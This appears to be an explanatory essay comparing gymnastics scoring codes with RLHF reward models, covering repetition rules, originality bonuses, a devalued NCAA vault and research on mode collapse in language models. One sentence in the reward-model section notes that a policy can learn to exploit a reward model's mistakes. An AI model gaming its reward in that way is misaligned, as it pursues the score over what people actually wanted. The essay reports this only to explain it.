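# Scoring systems that resist stylistic convergence, from gymnastics codes to reward models

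## What do a gymnastics code and a reward model have in common?

In artistic gymnastics, gymnasts perform short routines on an apparatus, and judges score them using a rulebook called the code of points. The international federation, FIG (since renamed World Gymnastics), writes the code for elite competition and revises it every Olympic cycle. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also scored. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting it to favor the kind that score well. In the best-known version of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is another model, called a reward model, which developers fit to people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

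Sameness is a problem in both gymnastics and language model training. Gymnasts have good reason to fill a routine with the skills that earn the most points for the least risk, and FIG has written rules to keep routines varied. Language models trained against a reward drift toward a few favoured answers and a recognisable style. Gymnastics has been revising its scoring for decades, so its record might help people who design rewards for models.

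### How judges score a routine

Under FIG's *Men's Artistic Gymnastics Code of Points 2025-2028* (2024), nine judges sit at each apparatus at the World Championships and the Olympic Games. Two work out the D-score for content, and seven work out the E-score for execution.

The D-score is a sum with no upper limit. The code's tables give every recognised skill, or element, its own number and a letter for its difficulty, from A (worth 0.1) through D (0.4) to J (1.0). The two D judges write the routine down in symbols and count eight elements, which are the dismount and the seven highest-valued of the rest. They then add points for element groups (the families of movement that each apparatus requires) and for certain direct connections between difficult elements.

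The E-score starts at 10 and can only go down. Each E judge works alone, deducting 0.1 for a small error, 0.3 for a medium one, 0.5 for a large one and a full point for a fall. With seven judges on the panel, the E-score is 10 minus the average of the middle three judges' total deductions.

An invented parallel bars routine has two C elements, three D elements, two E elements and an E dismount, worth 3.3 in total. If each of the three element groups earns its full 0.5, and the dismount earns its own value again as a group bonus, the D-score is 5.3. If the seven judges deduct 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, the middle three deductions average 1.467, giving an E-score of 8.533 and a mark of 13.833. Vault is simpler because each vault has one listed value, so everyone who performs it gets the same D-score.

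FIG lists five purposes for the code, including objective evaluation, finding the best gymnast, and guiding coaches and gymnasts "in the composition of competition exercises". Variety is not among them, and appears only later, in the article on element groups, which FIG intends to "enhance the variety of movement in the construction of an exercise". The federation expects coaches to plan routines around the code, and they do, so changing the tables changes what gymnasts train. According to Inside Gymnastics' *Breaking Down the 2028 Men's Code of Points*, the men's code for the current cycle cut the number of counting skills from ten to eight and is perhaps the broadest overhaul since FIG adopted open-ended scoring. FIG also updates the code between Olympics. It published this one in July 2024 and lists an updated edition dated April 2025.

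### How a reward model scores an answer

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still under revision in November 2026, breaks RLHF into three steps. The first is to train a language model that can follow a user's instructions, usually by supervised fine-tuning, which means training on demonstrations of good answers.

The second step is to collect human preferences and fit the reward model to them. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used about 64,000 comparisons, in each of which a paid annotator had read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and picked the better summary. The reward model learns to score summaries so that the gap between two scores predicts which summary the annotator would pick. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of zero predicts that either summary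 is equally likely to be picked, and a gap of about 1.4 predicts that four annotators in five will pick the higher-scoring one. A score of 3 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another score, whereas every tenth in a gymnastics mark traces back to an element or an error.

In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a given prompt. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. To limit this, researchers add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, the reference model was the one produced by supervised fine-tuning.

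Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of this later training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Lambert says preference training is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If reward training makes models sound alike, this is a natural place to look for the cause.

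### Why high scorers come to resemble one another

Suppose a gymnast can fill an element group with a C, a D or an E element. For most groups, the code gives 0.3 group points for a C and 0.5 for a D or anything harder. Going from C to D therefore gains 0.3 (0.1 for difficulty and 0.2 for the group), while going from D to E gains only 0.1. The code also requires execution judges to deduct the same amount for an error of a given size, however hard the element is, so one extra small error on the E element cancels its advantage. A gymnast who is a little less clean on the harder skill should therefore choose the D. If several D elements would do, the best choice is the one that is easiest to perform cleanly. If that is the same element for most gymnasts, most of them will end up performing it, even if they don't copy each other and the judges don't favor it.

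Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give an example from language models. They asked a model trained with DPO for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. In both sample stories they print, the doctor is called Dr. Amelia and the relative is her ailing father. The stories are competent, but thousands of other names would have done as well, and it is hard to believe that the people who supplied the preferences had strong views about the doctor's name.

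Slocum and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which turns a modest lead among raters into a near-certain answer from the policy. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and the reference model was equally likely to give either. At a commonly used strength of the KL penalty, the ideal policy under RLHF or DPO gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. The policy is maximizing its training objective, much as the gymnast was maximizing a score.

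Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, meaning that a policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of response when others are equally good. A model that used to give five different answers to a sum and now gives only the right one has become less varied, but this isn't mode collapse, because the lost answers were wrong. The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes odder symptoms, such as models that refuse to write poetry that doesn't rhyme. There is good evidence that training after the initial stage tends to reduce variety, though it is harder to tell how much of the loss is harmful. Kirk and colleagues found substantially less variety after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found losses in a recent family of openly released models.

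### Where to look for sameness

The complaint that routines are all the same can refer to one routine, one gymnast or a whole sport, and complaints about language models are ambiguous in the same way.

Variety within one performance is how different the parts of a single routine or response are from one another. A floor exercise made almost entirely of similar tumbling has little of it. The element groups are meant to prevent this, as is a rule that at most four of the counting elements may come from any one group. A language model's response can also have this kind of variety. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors where one would have done. Each of those responses is varied within itself, but a model that gave the same list of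 metaphors fifty times would be little better than one that repeated a single metaphor fifty times.

That repetition is a lack of variety across samples, the differences between one model's responses to the same prompt, and it is where mode collapse shows up. The nearest equivalent in gymnastics is variety in one athlete's routines from one competition to the next, which the code doesn't score. Judges score each exercise by itself, so a gymnast loses no points for performing the same bar routine in qualification and in the final. To measure variety across samples in models, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared the responses within each set. They also compared responses to different prompts and found that, on some of their measures, RLHF had made even those more alike, which looks more like a general style than a preferred answer to a particular prompt.

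Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, did something similar with 100 open-ended requests and 50 responses per model. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Much of that similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that their typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. But answering the same question doesn't explain all of it, because the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

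Variety across a field is the difference between many athletes' routines, or between the outputs of many models. If all eight finalists on vault choose the same vault, the field has none, however well each of them performs it. The listed value doesn't drop because the vault is popular that day. When variety of this sort declines among models, or among the people who use them, researchers speak of homogenization. Jiang and colleagues found two models returning exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." (Both were Qwen models, from one developer, which makes the coincidence less surprising than it first looks.)

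In the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found much weaker evidence of the second group. When they repeated the exercise with their 15 models and labelled what each response compared time to, a river appeared in 80.5% of responses and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. In a set of responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, the river's share was 90.2% and that of weaving images was 3.3%.

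It is less clear whether the river is a symptom of anything. It is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and neither team has a reliable sample of what people write when given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from online workers, but set the submissions aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

A change in variety at one level need not carry over to the others. If ten gymnasts each invented a different routine and performed it unchanged for four years, the field would be varied even though no athlete's routine ever changed. Ten models could likewise each repeat a different metaphor. Conversely, the element groups could make each routine more varied while all gymnasts converged on the same one. This matters when applying lessons from sport to language models, because the rule that FIG justifies by variety applies within one performance,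 while the worry about language models mostly concerns variety across a model's samples and across models.

### Which parts of the comparison line up

| In gymnastics | In model training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Code of points | Reward function: whatever rule assigns a number to an output | Doubtful for RLHF, where nobody writes the criteria down; closer where the reward follows a written list |
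| Judge | Reward model | Fairly well: each turns a performance into a number |
| Athlete | Policy | Doubtful: many rivals on one side, one probability distribution on the other |
| Code revision | Reward revision | Doubtful: gymnasts can read the new code, while a policy under RLHF receives only new scores |

The first row depends on the kind of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models, which is roughly like a sport dropping its code and choosing judges for their taste. Hand-written rewards are still used, though. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) covers rewards based on explicit rules, such as checks on whether an answer is correct or in the required format. Developers can also use a rubric reward, where a model checks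 each response against a written list of criteria, in a way that is probably familiar to gymnastics judges.

Three of the four rows are in doubt, so we can't assume the comparison holds. It is still a reason to examine what effect the rules against repetition and the credit for new skills had on routines, and whether anything that worked in gymnastics would also keep a language model's outputs varied.

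## How does the current gymnastics code treat repetition and new skills?

Under both the men's and women's codes, a gymnast can't earn difficulty credit twice for the same skill. Neither code has a bonus for inventing a new skill, though the inventor's name goes into the rulebook. A gymnast can also copy a rival's whole routine without losing points.

The rules against repetition have a lot to do with how gymnastics came to reward difficulty without an upper limit.

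### Why the score has no ceiling

Before 2006, each routine had a start value based on its content, capped at 10.0, and judges took deductions from it. Once a routine reached the cap, adding a harder skill increased the gymnast's risk with no chance of a higher mark. Judges also had no way to separate a very hard routine from one just hard enough to reach the cap.

Errors at the 2004 Athens Olympics added to the pressure for change. In the men's all-around final, judges gave Yang Tae-young of South Korea a start value of 9.9 on parallel bars when his routine should have started from 10.0. He finished third, 0.049 points behind the winner. FIG's 2006 code scored content and execution separately and set no upper limit on the content score.

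The code still limits how much a single element can be worth. According to World Gymnastics' *Women's Artistic Gymnastics Help Desk* (2026), which explains the women's code to judges through examples, no element can be worth more than 1.00, the same as the deduction for a fall, and no dance element on beam or floor can be worth more than an E (0.5).

The easiest way for a gymnast to raise an unlimited sum might be to keep repeating their most valuable skill. FIG prevents this by limiting how many elements count and giving no credit for repeats.

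FIG doesn't explain in the men's code why it cut the counting elements from ten to eight. In a later newsletter, FIG's men's technical committee, which oversees the code, reported mostly positive feedback on the cut and said it would keep looking for ways to simplify judging. The cut was therefore probably meant at least partly to simplify judging, since two judges have to agree on the value of every counting element and now have two fewer to agree on.

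Variety could increase or decrease as a result. A gymnast no longer needs to pad his routine with two easy skills that everyone else also has, but he also has two fewer places for something different. He can stop at six elements without penalty, but if he performs only five, the judges deduct 3.0 points for a short exercise.

### What a repeated element earns in the men's code

In FIG's *Code of Points 2025-2028* (2024), each numbered element earns difficulty once per exercise. A gymnast may perform the element again, but the second copy brings no difficulty and no connection points. The execution judges still deduct for any errors in it, so a repeat can't raise his score and may well lower it. (If he falls during an element, he can usually try it again for credit, because the failed attempt earned nothing.)

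FIG also rewards gymnasts for covering different element groups, and the reward can be large. Suppose a gymnast has room for one more counting element and has not yet shown anything from group I. An A element from that group, the easiest kind, would earn him 0.1 for difficulty and 0.5 for the group. The total of 0.6 is as much as he would get for an F from a group he has already covered. He gets the group credit only once, so a second A from group I would add just 0.1.

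At most four elements from any one group can count, so a fifth earns nothing. If a gymnast performs five E elements from one group and a B from another, the judges may have to skip one of the Es and count the B. The limit encourages gymnasts to mix movements, but only coarsely, since four elements from the same group can be very similar and still count in full.

There is now an exception on horizontal bar. *Changes to the MAG CoP* (Zunich, 2025) lists the substantive differences between the July 2024 and April 2025 editions of the men's code. The list is unofficial, though Butch Zunich is a member of the men's technical committee. One change allows a gymnast a fifth flight element (letting go of the bar and catching it again) if he connects at least two flights worth C or more. FIG seems to have accepted a little less variety in return for a more spectacular combination.

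### When are two elements the same?

The rule against repeats depends on what counts as a repeat. If every element with its own number counted as different, a gymnast could collect credit for several small variations on one skill. FIG deals with this through "special repetition" rules, which are most elaborate on pommel horse.

One of these rules concerns the Russian wendeswing, in which the gymnast pivots on his hands while his legs swing around the horse. At most two can earn value in an exercise, including the dismount, and two in the same part of the horse count as a repetition even if he turns further in one of them. In FIG's example, a gymnast turns 720° between the pommels and later turns 1080° there. He gets E value for the second and nothing for the first.

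On pommel horse, a gymnast can also get credit for at most two handstand elements before the dismount and at most four elements in flairs, which are circles with the legs apart. In some families of skills, only one version counts. A gymnast who performs both the Nin Reyes and the Nin Reyes 2, two closely related ways of travelling along the horse, gets credit only for the harder one. If he performs the Nin Reyes and a Keikha 4 instead, both count, even though the Keikha 4 has the same identification number as the Nin Reyes 2. Here a judge needs to know which family each skill belongs to, because the number is a poor guide to whether two skills are too similar.

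FIG has separate limits for rings, where many differently numbered elements end in the same few strength holds. On floor, a gymnast can earn difficulty for only one strength element and one element from the family of circles, flairs and Russian wendeswings.

On floor, the gymnast must also visit all four corners and can't use the same diagonal more than twice in a row. Breaking either rule brings a 0.3 deduction. The Japan Gymnastics Association's *体操競技男子2025年版採点規則情報（Ver.2.0）* (2025), a Japanese summary of the April 2025 changes, includes the diagonal deduction among the revised table entries and confirms that judges take it only once.

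But some pommel horse sequences gain value when the gymnast performs an element twice. For example, FIG counts two "direct Stöckli Bs" (turning elements on one pommel) followed without a break by a "direct Stöckli A" as a single D element, and allows only one such sequence per exercise.

FIG can also change what counts as a repeat by editing the tables. In the July 2024 edition, the tucked Tsukahara (a double backward salto with a full turn) and the tucked Arabian double front (a backward takeoff, a half turn and two forward saltos) had separate numbers on floor. Each was worth a D, or 0.4. Zunich reports that the April 2025 edition puts both in the same box. Neither skill lost any value, but a gymnast who performs both should now get 0.4 for the pair instead of 0.8.

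### How the women's code differs

The women's D-score also includes eight elements, up to 2.00 points for four composition requirements, and connection value for certain combinations. On beam and floor, three of the eight places are reserved for acrobatic elements and three for dance elements. World Gymnastics gives the example of a gymnast who performs ten acrobatic elements and one dance element. Only six count, because acrobatic elements can fill at most five places and she has only one dance element for the other three.

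Women also earn difficulty only once per element. To decide whether two elements are the same, judges usually start with their numbers in the table, but they also consider the direction and shape of the movement. On uneven bars, for example, the Gienger and the Deltchev are both releases that combine a salto with a half turn, but they are different elements because the saltos rotate in different directions.

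What matters is the element that the judges recognise, which may not be the one the gymnast intended. The help desk distinguishes three ways a first attempt can go wrong:

- She may accidentally perform another element from the table. If she attempts a turn with her leg held up and lets the leg drop, for example, the judges may credit an easier turn. When she later performs the intended turn correctly, both count.
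- She may perform the intended element badly enough to lose one letter of difficulty, without the result matching anything else in the table. If she performs it again, even perfectly, it is a repetition and earns nothing.
- She may get no credit at all, in which case a correct second attempt earns full difficulty.

Judges evaluate women's routines in chronological order, but under the men's special repetition rules they count the hardest version first. A man who does the easier of two related skills first therefore loses credit only for the easier one. A woman who gets reduced credit for an element can't replace it with a better attempt.

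The problem of near-duplicates is especially clear on uneven bars, where a casual spectator might take eight named skills for one. FIG's *Newsletter* (2026) lists all the women's elements named after gymnasts. The Hindorff, the Shang and the Zhang all begin with a clear hip circle, after which the gymnast lets go, passes backward over the high bar and catches it again. They differ in whether her legs are apart, her hips are bent or her body is straight. The Ricna and the Downie cover the first two shapes but begin with a Stalder circle. The Ray, the Church and the Nabieva cover all three but begin with the feet on the bar.

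All eight are versions of a release called the Tkatchev. The women's code has a "Tkatchev principle", a similar principle for a release called the Jaeger, and a broader "root skill" rule for elements based on the same basic movement. Under these rules, an element can lose its difficulty credit for being too closely related to others in the routine, even if the gymnast hasn't performed that exact element before. In one of the help desk's examples, a Tkatchev from a Stalder circle earns no difficulty credit for this reason, though it still counts toward the minimum length of the exercise.

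The women's code also has a limit specific to one popular skill, the turn in tuck stand. In this skill, often called a wolf turn, the gymnast spins in a crouch on one leg with the other stretched out. She gets difficulty credit for only one per exercise. This stops her from building a routine out of wolf turns, but every gymnast in the competition can still do one.

Composition requirements also discourage repetition. One element can satisfy several requirements, but a gymnast can't repeat it to satisfy another. If she repeats a flic-flac (a backward handspring) to complete her acrobatic series on beam, she gets no credit for the series, although the first flic-flac may still meet a different requirement.

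The code allows more repetition for connection value than for difficulty. Within one connection, a gymnast can perform the same element twice on bars, or the same acrobatic element twice on beam or floor. The second performance adds no difficulty, but the combination can earn a bonus. For example, two identical A elements followed by a D in one floor series earn 0.10. This allowance doesn't apply to dance elements, and an element that has already earned connection value generally can't earn it again in a different connection.

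### How a new skill enters the tables

A male gymnast must request a difficulty rating before performing a skill that isn't in the tables. He or his coach sends the request in writing to the president of the superior jury, the body that supervises the judges, at least 24 hours before podium training (the official rehearsal in the competition hall). FIG guarantees him a written answer within a reasonable time before the competition starts, but the rating is provisional. At other competitions, the local technical authorities can give a provisional rating.

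The gymnast then has to perform the element. It can be named after him only if he is the first to perform it internationally at an eligible FIG competition, it is worth at least a C, and he does not fall. Afterward, his federation sends a video to the president of the technical committee. The competition's technical delegate also sends the official video, any drawing the coach supplied, and details of the provisional rating. The committee studies the performance before it confirms the value and the name. If several gymnasts perform the same new element at the same competition, it is named after all of them.

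The women's procedure is similar. Coaches submit new elements on a form, and the D judges and superior jury can watch them during podium training. FIG's newsletter of February 2026 confirmed six women's elements from the previous year:

| Gymnast | Apparatus | New element | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yihan, China | Bars | Straight-body Tkatchev from a clear hip circle | G (0.7) |
| Yang Fanyuwei, China | Bars | Straight-body Jaeger with a full turn | G (0.7) |
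| Minamino Yume, Japan | Bars | Piked Jaeger with a full turn | F (0.6) |
| Okamura Mana, Japan | Bars | Half turn into a piked double backward salto dismount | D (0.4) |
| Celeste Mordenti, Luxembourg | Beam | Tucked backward salto dismount with a double twist | C (0.3) |
| Maïana Prat, France | Floor | Split leap to ring position with a full turn | E (0.5) |

FIG also promised an updated code that would include them. The latest women's edition on *Rules*, FIG's page of current documents, is dated 13 March 2026.

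Most of these new skills are close to earlier ones. Minamino and Yang added a full turn to the same release in two different body positions. Okamura's dismount is a piked version of one that Fan Yilin performed tucked in 2017. Mordenti's shares its table entry with the straight-body version. FIG counts a skill as new if nobody has successfully performed it before in an eligible competition, which is a much looser standard than most people would use for originality.

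Even so, a small variation can be extremely difficult, and gymnasts earn points for difficulty. Zhang's release is rated G for its difficulty. She gets no extra points for doing it first, and the next gymnast who performs it also gets 0.7. Some earlier codes had an explicit bonus for originality, but the D-score no longer does.

The inventor of a new element gets her name in the code. After the Paris Olympics, FIG's men's technical committee wrote that the gymnasts behind the cycle's new elements would "live on in history". The women's list includes a one-and-a-half-turn bar element that Liubov Burda of the Soviet Union performed at the 1968 Olympics. It's hard to know how much the prospect of a name motivates gymnasts, who also want to win. But unlike a points bonus, naming doesn't require judges to decide during a competition how original something is.

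For safety reasons, FIG does not accept new men's floor elements that end in a roll-out or in front support.

### One routine, performed by two gymnasts

An invented uneven bars routine shows how the rules work together. The gymnast has seven different elements worth a total of 2.9: an F, an E, three Ds (including her dismount) and two Cs. She meets all four composition requirements and earns 0.2 in connection value. For her eighth element, she can either repeat the F or perform a third, different C. Suppose the rules about related skills affect neither choice, and her execution deductions total 2.0 either way.

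| | Repeats the F | Performs a different C |
|---|---|---|
| First seven elements | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Eighth element | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Composition requirements | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Connection value | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D-score | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| E-score | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Mark | 13.1 | 13.4 |

The F is her most valuable skill the first time she performs it, but the second time it is worth less than any A she hasn't yet shown. Assuming equal execution deductions also favors the repeat, because an F is harder to perform cleanly than a C. In practice, she would probably lose more than 0.3 by repeating the F.

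Suppose a second gymnast performs the 13.4 routine immediately afterward, with the same eight elements in the same order and the same errors. The D judges add up her elements from the same table and get 5.4. Her E-score is 8.0, so she also gets 13.4.

None of the rules discussed so far would lower a gymnast's score for copying another gymnast. The rule against repeats, the root skill rule, the Tkatchev principle and the composition requirements cover only elements within her own exercise. In the men's code, FIG tells execution judges to compare each performance with a perfect one, so what the previous gymnast did should not affect the execution score. The article that begins "An exercise may not be repeated" applies to a gymnast who wants to restart his own routine after an interruption, not to copying.

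On beam and floor, women also face artistry deductions, which judges enter separately from those for execution. These concern the quality of the performance, including its rhythm and choreography. A judge's memory of an earlier routine seems most likely to affect these deductions, since a choreographed sequence may look less creative the second time. Any such effect would come from the judge's taste, because there is no set deduction for resembling a rival. An original routine with poor rhythm could easily lose more points than a well-performed copy.

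The current codes therefore enforce variety only within a routine, and may even reduce it across the field. If every gymnast must meet the same four composition requirements, all their routines will have some content in common. On women's floor, one requirement is a dance passage that creates a large, flowing pattern of movement. In its February 2026 newsletter, FIG clarified that a gymnast gets no credit for the passage if she stops, poses, takes walking steps or makes small jumps from two feet. Clarifications like this help judges to be consistent, but they leave gymnasts with fewer ways to meet the requirement.

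FIG looks at the field as a whole between competitions. After each men's event, the D judges have two weeks to send the content of all the exercises to the technical committee's president, and the superior jury's report includes an analysis of the D-scores. The committee can then change the rules if it dislikes where the sport is heading.

In men's gymnastics, a dismount's value counted a second time as group credit, so moving up one difficulty letter was worth 0.2 on the dismount, compared with 0.1 for most other elements. Dismounts got harder, to the point where FIG saw a potential safety problem. Since 1 January 2026, FIG has capped the group credit for dismounts at 0.5 on pommel horse, rings, parallel bars and horizontal bar. A G dismount is now worth 1.2 points instead of 1.4.

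In this case, FIG was worried about danger, and the cap is the same whether everyone performs a dismount or only one gymnast can do it. Under a rarity-dependent reward, a skill would instead lose value as it became common and gain value as it became rare.

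## Have rules against repetition and bonuses for originality made performances more varied?

Scoring rules have sometimes changed which skills athletes choose, but there is little evidence that they have made athletes' performances less alike. In the best-documented case, American college gymnasts performed one vault so often that their coaches cut its value. Many gymnasts switched, mostly to the same replacement. Gymnastics judges also awarded a bonus for originality for about 25 years before FIG abolished it, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on variety.

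### The bonus for risk, originality and virtuosity

In the mid-1960s, a male gymnast could score a perfect 10 with a conventional routine if it met the requirements and he made no mistakes. In 1966 Arthur Gander, who led FIG's men's technical committee, said that nobody should win a world title without showing risk, originality and virtuosity. Gymnastics History's *1968*, a guide to that year's men's code, describes how FIG built this principle into the scoring. In apparatus finals, a gymnast who merely met the requirements could now score at most 9.7. To earn the last 0.3, he had to show exceptional risk, originality or virtuosity.

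Risk and originality concerned the content of a routine, while virtuosity concerned how the gymnast performed it. FIG wrote that a virtuoso could "capture the souls of the spectators", an effect that is hard to score in tenths of a point.

In a supplement to the men's code, FIG soon doubled the bonus in apparatus finals and added a smaller one in the new all-around final, according to Gymnastics History's *1971* (2022). Gymnastics History's *1975* reports that FIG later extended the bonus to every men's competition.

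| Code | Where the bonus applied | Highest mark without it | Bonus available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1968 | Apparatus finals | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Men, 1971 | All-around final | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Men, 1971 | Apparatus finals | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Men, 1975 | All competitions | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Women, 1979 | Optional routines | 9.5 | 0.5 |

(An optional routine is one that the gymnast composes. Until 1996, gymnasts also performed compulsory routines, which were the same for everyone.)

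Women's gymnastics did not get a bonus until 1979, and for much of the 1970s the women's technical committee was trying to hold difficulty down. In 1973 it tried and failed to ban some of the skills Olga Korbut had made famous at the Munich Olympics. Gymnastics History's *1979* traces the women's bonus to a Soviet proposal at a FIG congress. The bonus was worth up to 0.5 points, with up to 0.20 for originality and the rest for risk and extra difficulty. Virtuosity earned up to 0.20 as part of the execution score.

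Under FIG's *Code of points* (1979), judges of men's gymnastics could give up to 0.2 points each for risk, originality and virtuosity, and in exceptional cases another 0.1 for risk or originality. No single element could earn more than 0.4. Judges also had to decide whether the originality lay in one or two elements, half the exercise or all of it. Extra difficulty earned no bonus unless the routine showed "real risk or real originality".

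In two of FIG's worked examples, the gymnasts each have 9.0 after losing 0.4 in deductions. One gets 0.1 for risk and 0.1 for virtuosity, and finishes with 9.2. The other gets 0.3 for originality and 0.1 for virtuosity, and finishes with 9.4. FIG was therefore willing to let originality make up for several small errors, if the judges could recognise that originality.

### From a judge's opinion to a published list

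According to a 1986 judging guide from USGF, the American federation, FIG's women's gymnastics code for 1985 to 1988 still offered up to 0.2 for originality, but tied the bonus to a list of specific elements. Each listed element was worth either 0.1 or 0.2.

The bonus was worth pursuing for a gymnast who could learn one of the listed elements. Suppose she chooses between an element on which she never falls and a listed element that earns a 0.2 bonus. If she falls, she loses 0.5 points and doesn't get the bonus. If she falls on the listed element with probability p, her average gain from choosing it is 0.2 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × p, ignoring smaller errors. This is positive if she falls less than about 29% of the time.

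But the list also changed what the bonus rewarded. A gymnast could earn 0.2 for an element that several of her rivals had already performed that day, because its place on the list didn't depend on how many people did it. And since the originality bonus was capped at 0.2, it gave her no reason to add a second such element. A list like this encourages every gymnast to choose one suitable element, and many may choose the same one.

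A gymnast's original skill might not be on the list. In its domestic programs, USGF extended the bonus to creative and unique skills and combinations, but even these had to be "similar to elements already listed". That is an odd condition to put on originality, though it gave judges something to compare a new skill with.

American men's gymnastics had a similar list by the early 1990s. Technique (1992), the federation's magazine, listed skills worth an extra 0.1 or 0.2, most of them under the heading "D+", meaning harder than the top difficulty category. On horizontal bar, a tucked Kovacs (a double salto over the bar) was worth 0.1 and a straight-body one 0.2. Only one horizontal bar skill was marked as receiving credit for originality instead of as a D+. A gymnast who thought another skill deserved D+ credit had to submit it for approval at least two weeks before a competition.

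Lists like these made judges more likely to agree, since they only had to recognise the element. But the lists also made originality hard to tell apart from difficulty.

### Why FIG dropped the bonus

FIG's *Code of points* (1993) abolished the men's bonus for risk and originality and kept virtuosity only for compulsory routines. FIG explained that the bonus had done too little to separate gymnasts' scores and that the committee had found "no appropriate definition which could be used in the practical aspect".

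Both reasons concern how well the bonus helped rank gymnasts, not whether it made routines more varied. FIG doesn't report that routines had stayed the same, or that gymnasts had responded to the bonus in the wrong way. A bonus can make routines more original and still fail to separate the gymnasts. If all eight finalists add something unusual and each gets 0.2 for it, their ranking doesn't change.

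FIG replaced the originality bonus with one for very difficult elements performed with good technique. FIG's *Code of Points* (1997) raised this new bonus by 0.4 points, to 1.4, which increased the reward for difficulty but still did not reward gymnasts for being different.

The women's bonus probably ended at the same time. Gymnastics Results' *The Code of Points*, an index of old rulebooks, includes a women's originality list that was valid for the 1991 World Championships. In the fan forum thread *Historical WAG COP Project*, a contributor reconstructs the start value of a floor routine under the 1993–1996 code. A base of 9.4, plus 0.3 for difficult elements and 0.3 for connections, adds up to 10.0 without any bonus for originality.

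In 1997 FIG still wanted variety, but it relied on required content to get it. Compulsory routines had just disappeared after about a century, and the men's committee adopted four principles for developing the sport without them. One was that exercises should include many different kinds of movement. The committee feared that gymnastics would slide into "sensationalism" without these principles. It kept special requirements on each apparatus except vault, to ensure variety and "conformity to developmental trends". These aims are awkward to combine, since every gymnast has to meet the same requirements.

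Abolishing compulsory routines may well have increased variety across the field more than any bonus did. Until then, gymnasts spent part of each major competition performing the same prescribed routines.

### Did the originality bonus work?

Gymnasts invented skills while the bonus existed, but they had also done so without it, so they evidently had other reasons to invent. Liubov Burda's bar element dates from 1968, 11 years before women could earn a bonus for originality. Korbut's skills also came before the bonus, when the women's committee was discouraging excessive difficulty.

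The effect of the bonus is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The 1975 men's code extended the bonus to all competitors, but it also halved the deduction for a fall from 1.0 to 0.5. The smaller deduction would have given gymnasts more reason to try unusual and risky skills even if the bonus had stayed as it was. Other rules also changed when the bonus ended in 1993. Yamada, writing in Japanese about women's gymnastics after the 1993 revision, describes new team rules that let a gymnast compete on only her best apparatus. If routines changed after 1993, an increase in specialists could be part of the reason.

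The years from 1971 to 1975 come closest to a natural experiment. The same top male gymnasts could compete in the team competition with no bonus, in the all-around final with a bonus of 0.3, and in apparatus finals with a bonus of 0.6. If the bonus encouraged originality, their routines should have become less conventional at each stage.

Even this comparison would be flawed, because FIG also required one C element (then the hardest category) in the team competition, two in the all-around final and three in apparatus finals, so a gymnast might have changed his routine just to meet that requirement. Comparing men with women, who had no bonus at any stage, might help a little, though the men's and women's codes differed in many other ways. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

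### What happened when colleges devalued a popular vault

American college gymnastics, run by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), still uses a maximum score of 10. In 2015, the most popular vault was the Yurchenko full. The gymnast does a round-off onto the springboard, springs backward onto the vaulting table, and then does a straight-body backward salto with one full twist. Six gymnasts vault for each team, and on some teams five or all six did this vault.

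For the 2016 season, the NCAA cut the Yurchenko full's start value from 10.0 to 9.95. FloGymnastics' *Notable NCAA Rules Modifications* reports that it made the same cut to the Yurchenko half, which has half a twist. Balance Beam Situation's *2016 Vaults in Review* (2016), a fan blog's analysis of the first season, says the changes were meant to increase variety and reward difficulty more. A gymnast could still start from 10.0 by adding another half twist to her full, making it a Yurchenko 1.5.

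The blog compared the line-ups of leading teams with those of the year before:

| Team | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 4 fulls | 3 fulls |
| Florida | 5 fulls | 4 fulls |
| UCLA | 5 fulls | 4 fulls |
| Utah | 5 fulls, one 1.5 | 5 fulls, one 1.5 |
| Alabama | One 1.5 for most of the season | Three 1.5s |
| Michigan | One 1.5 for most of the season | Three 1.5s |

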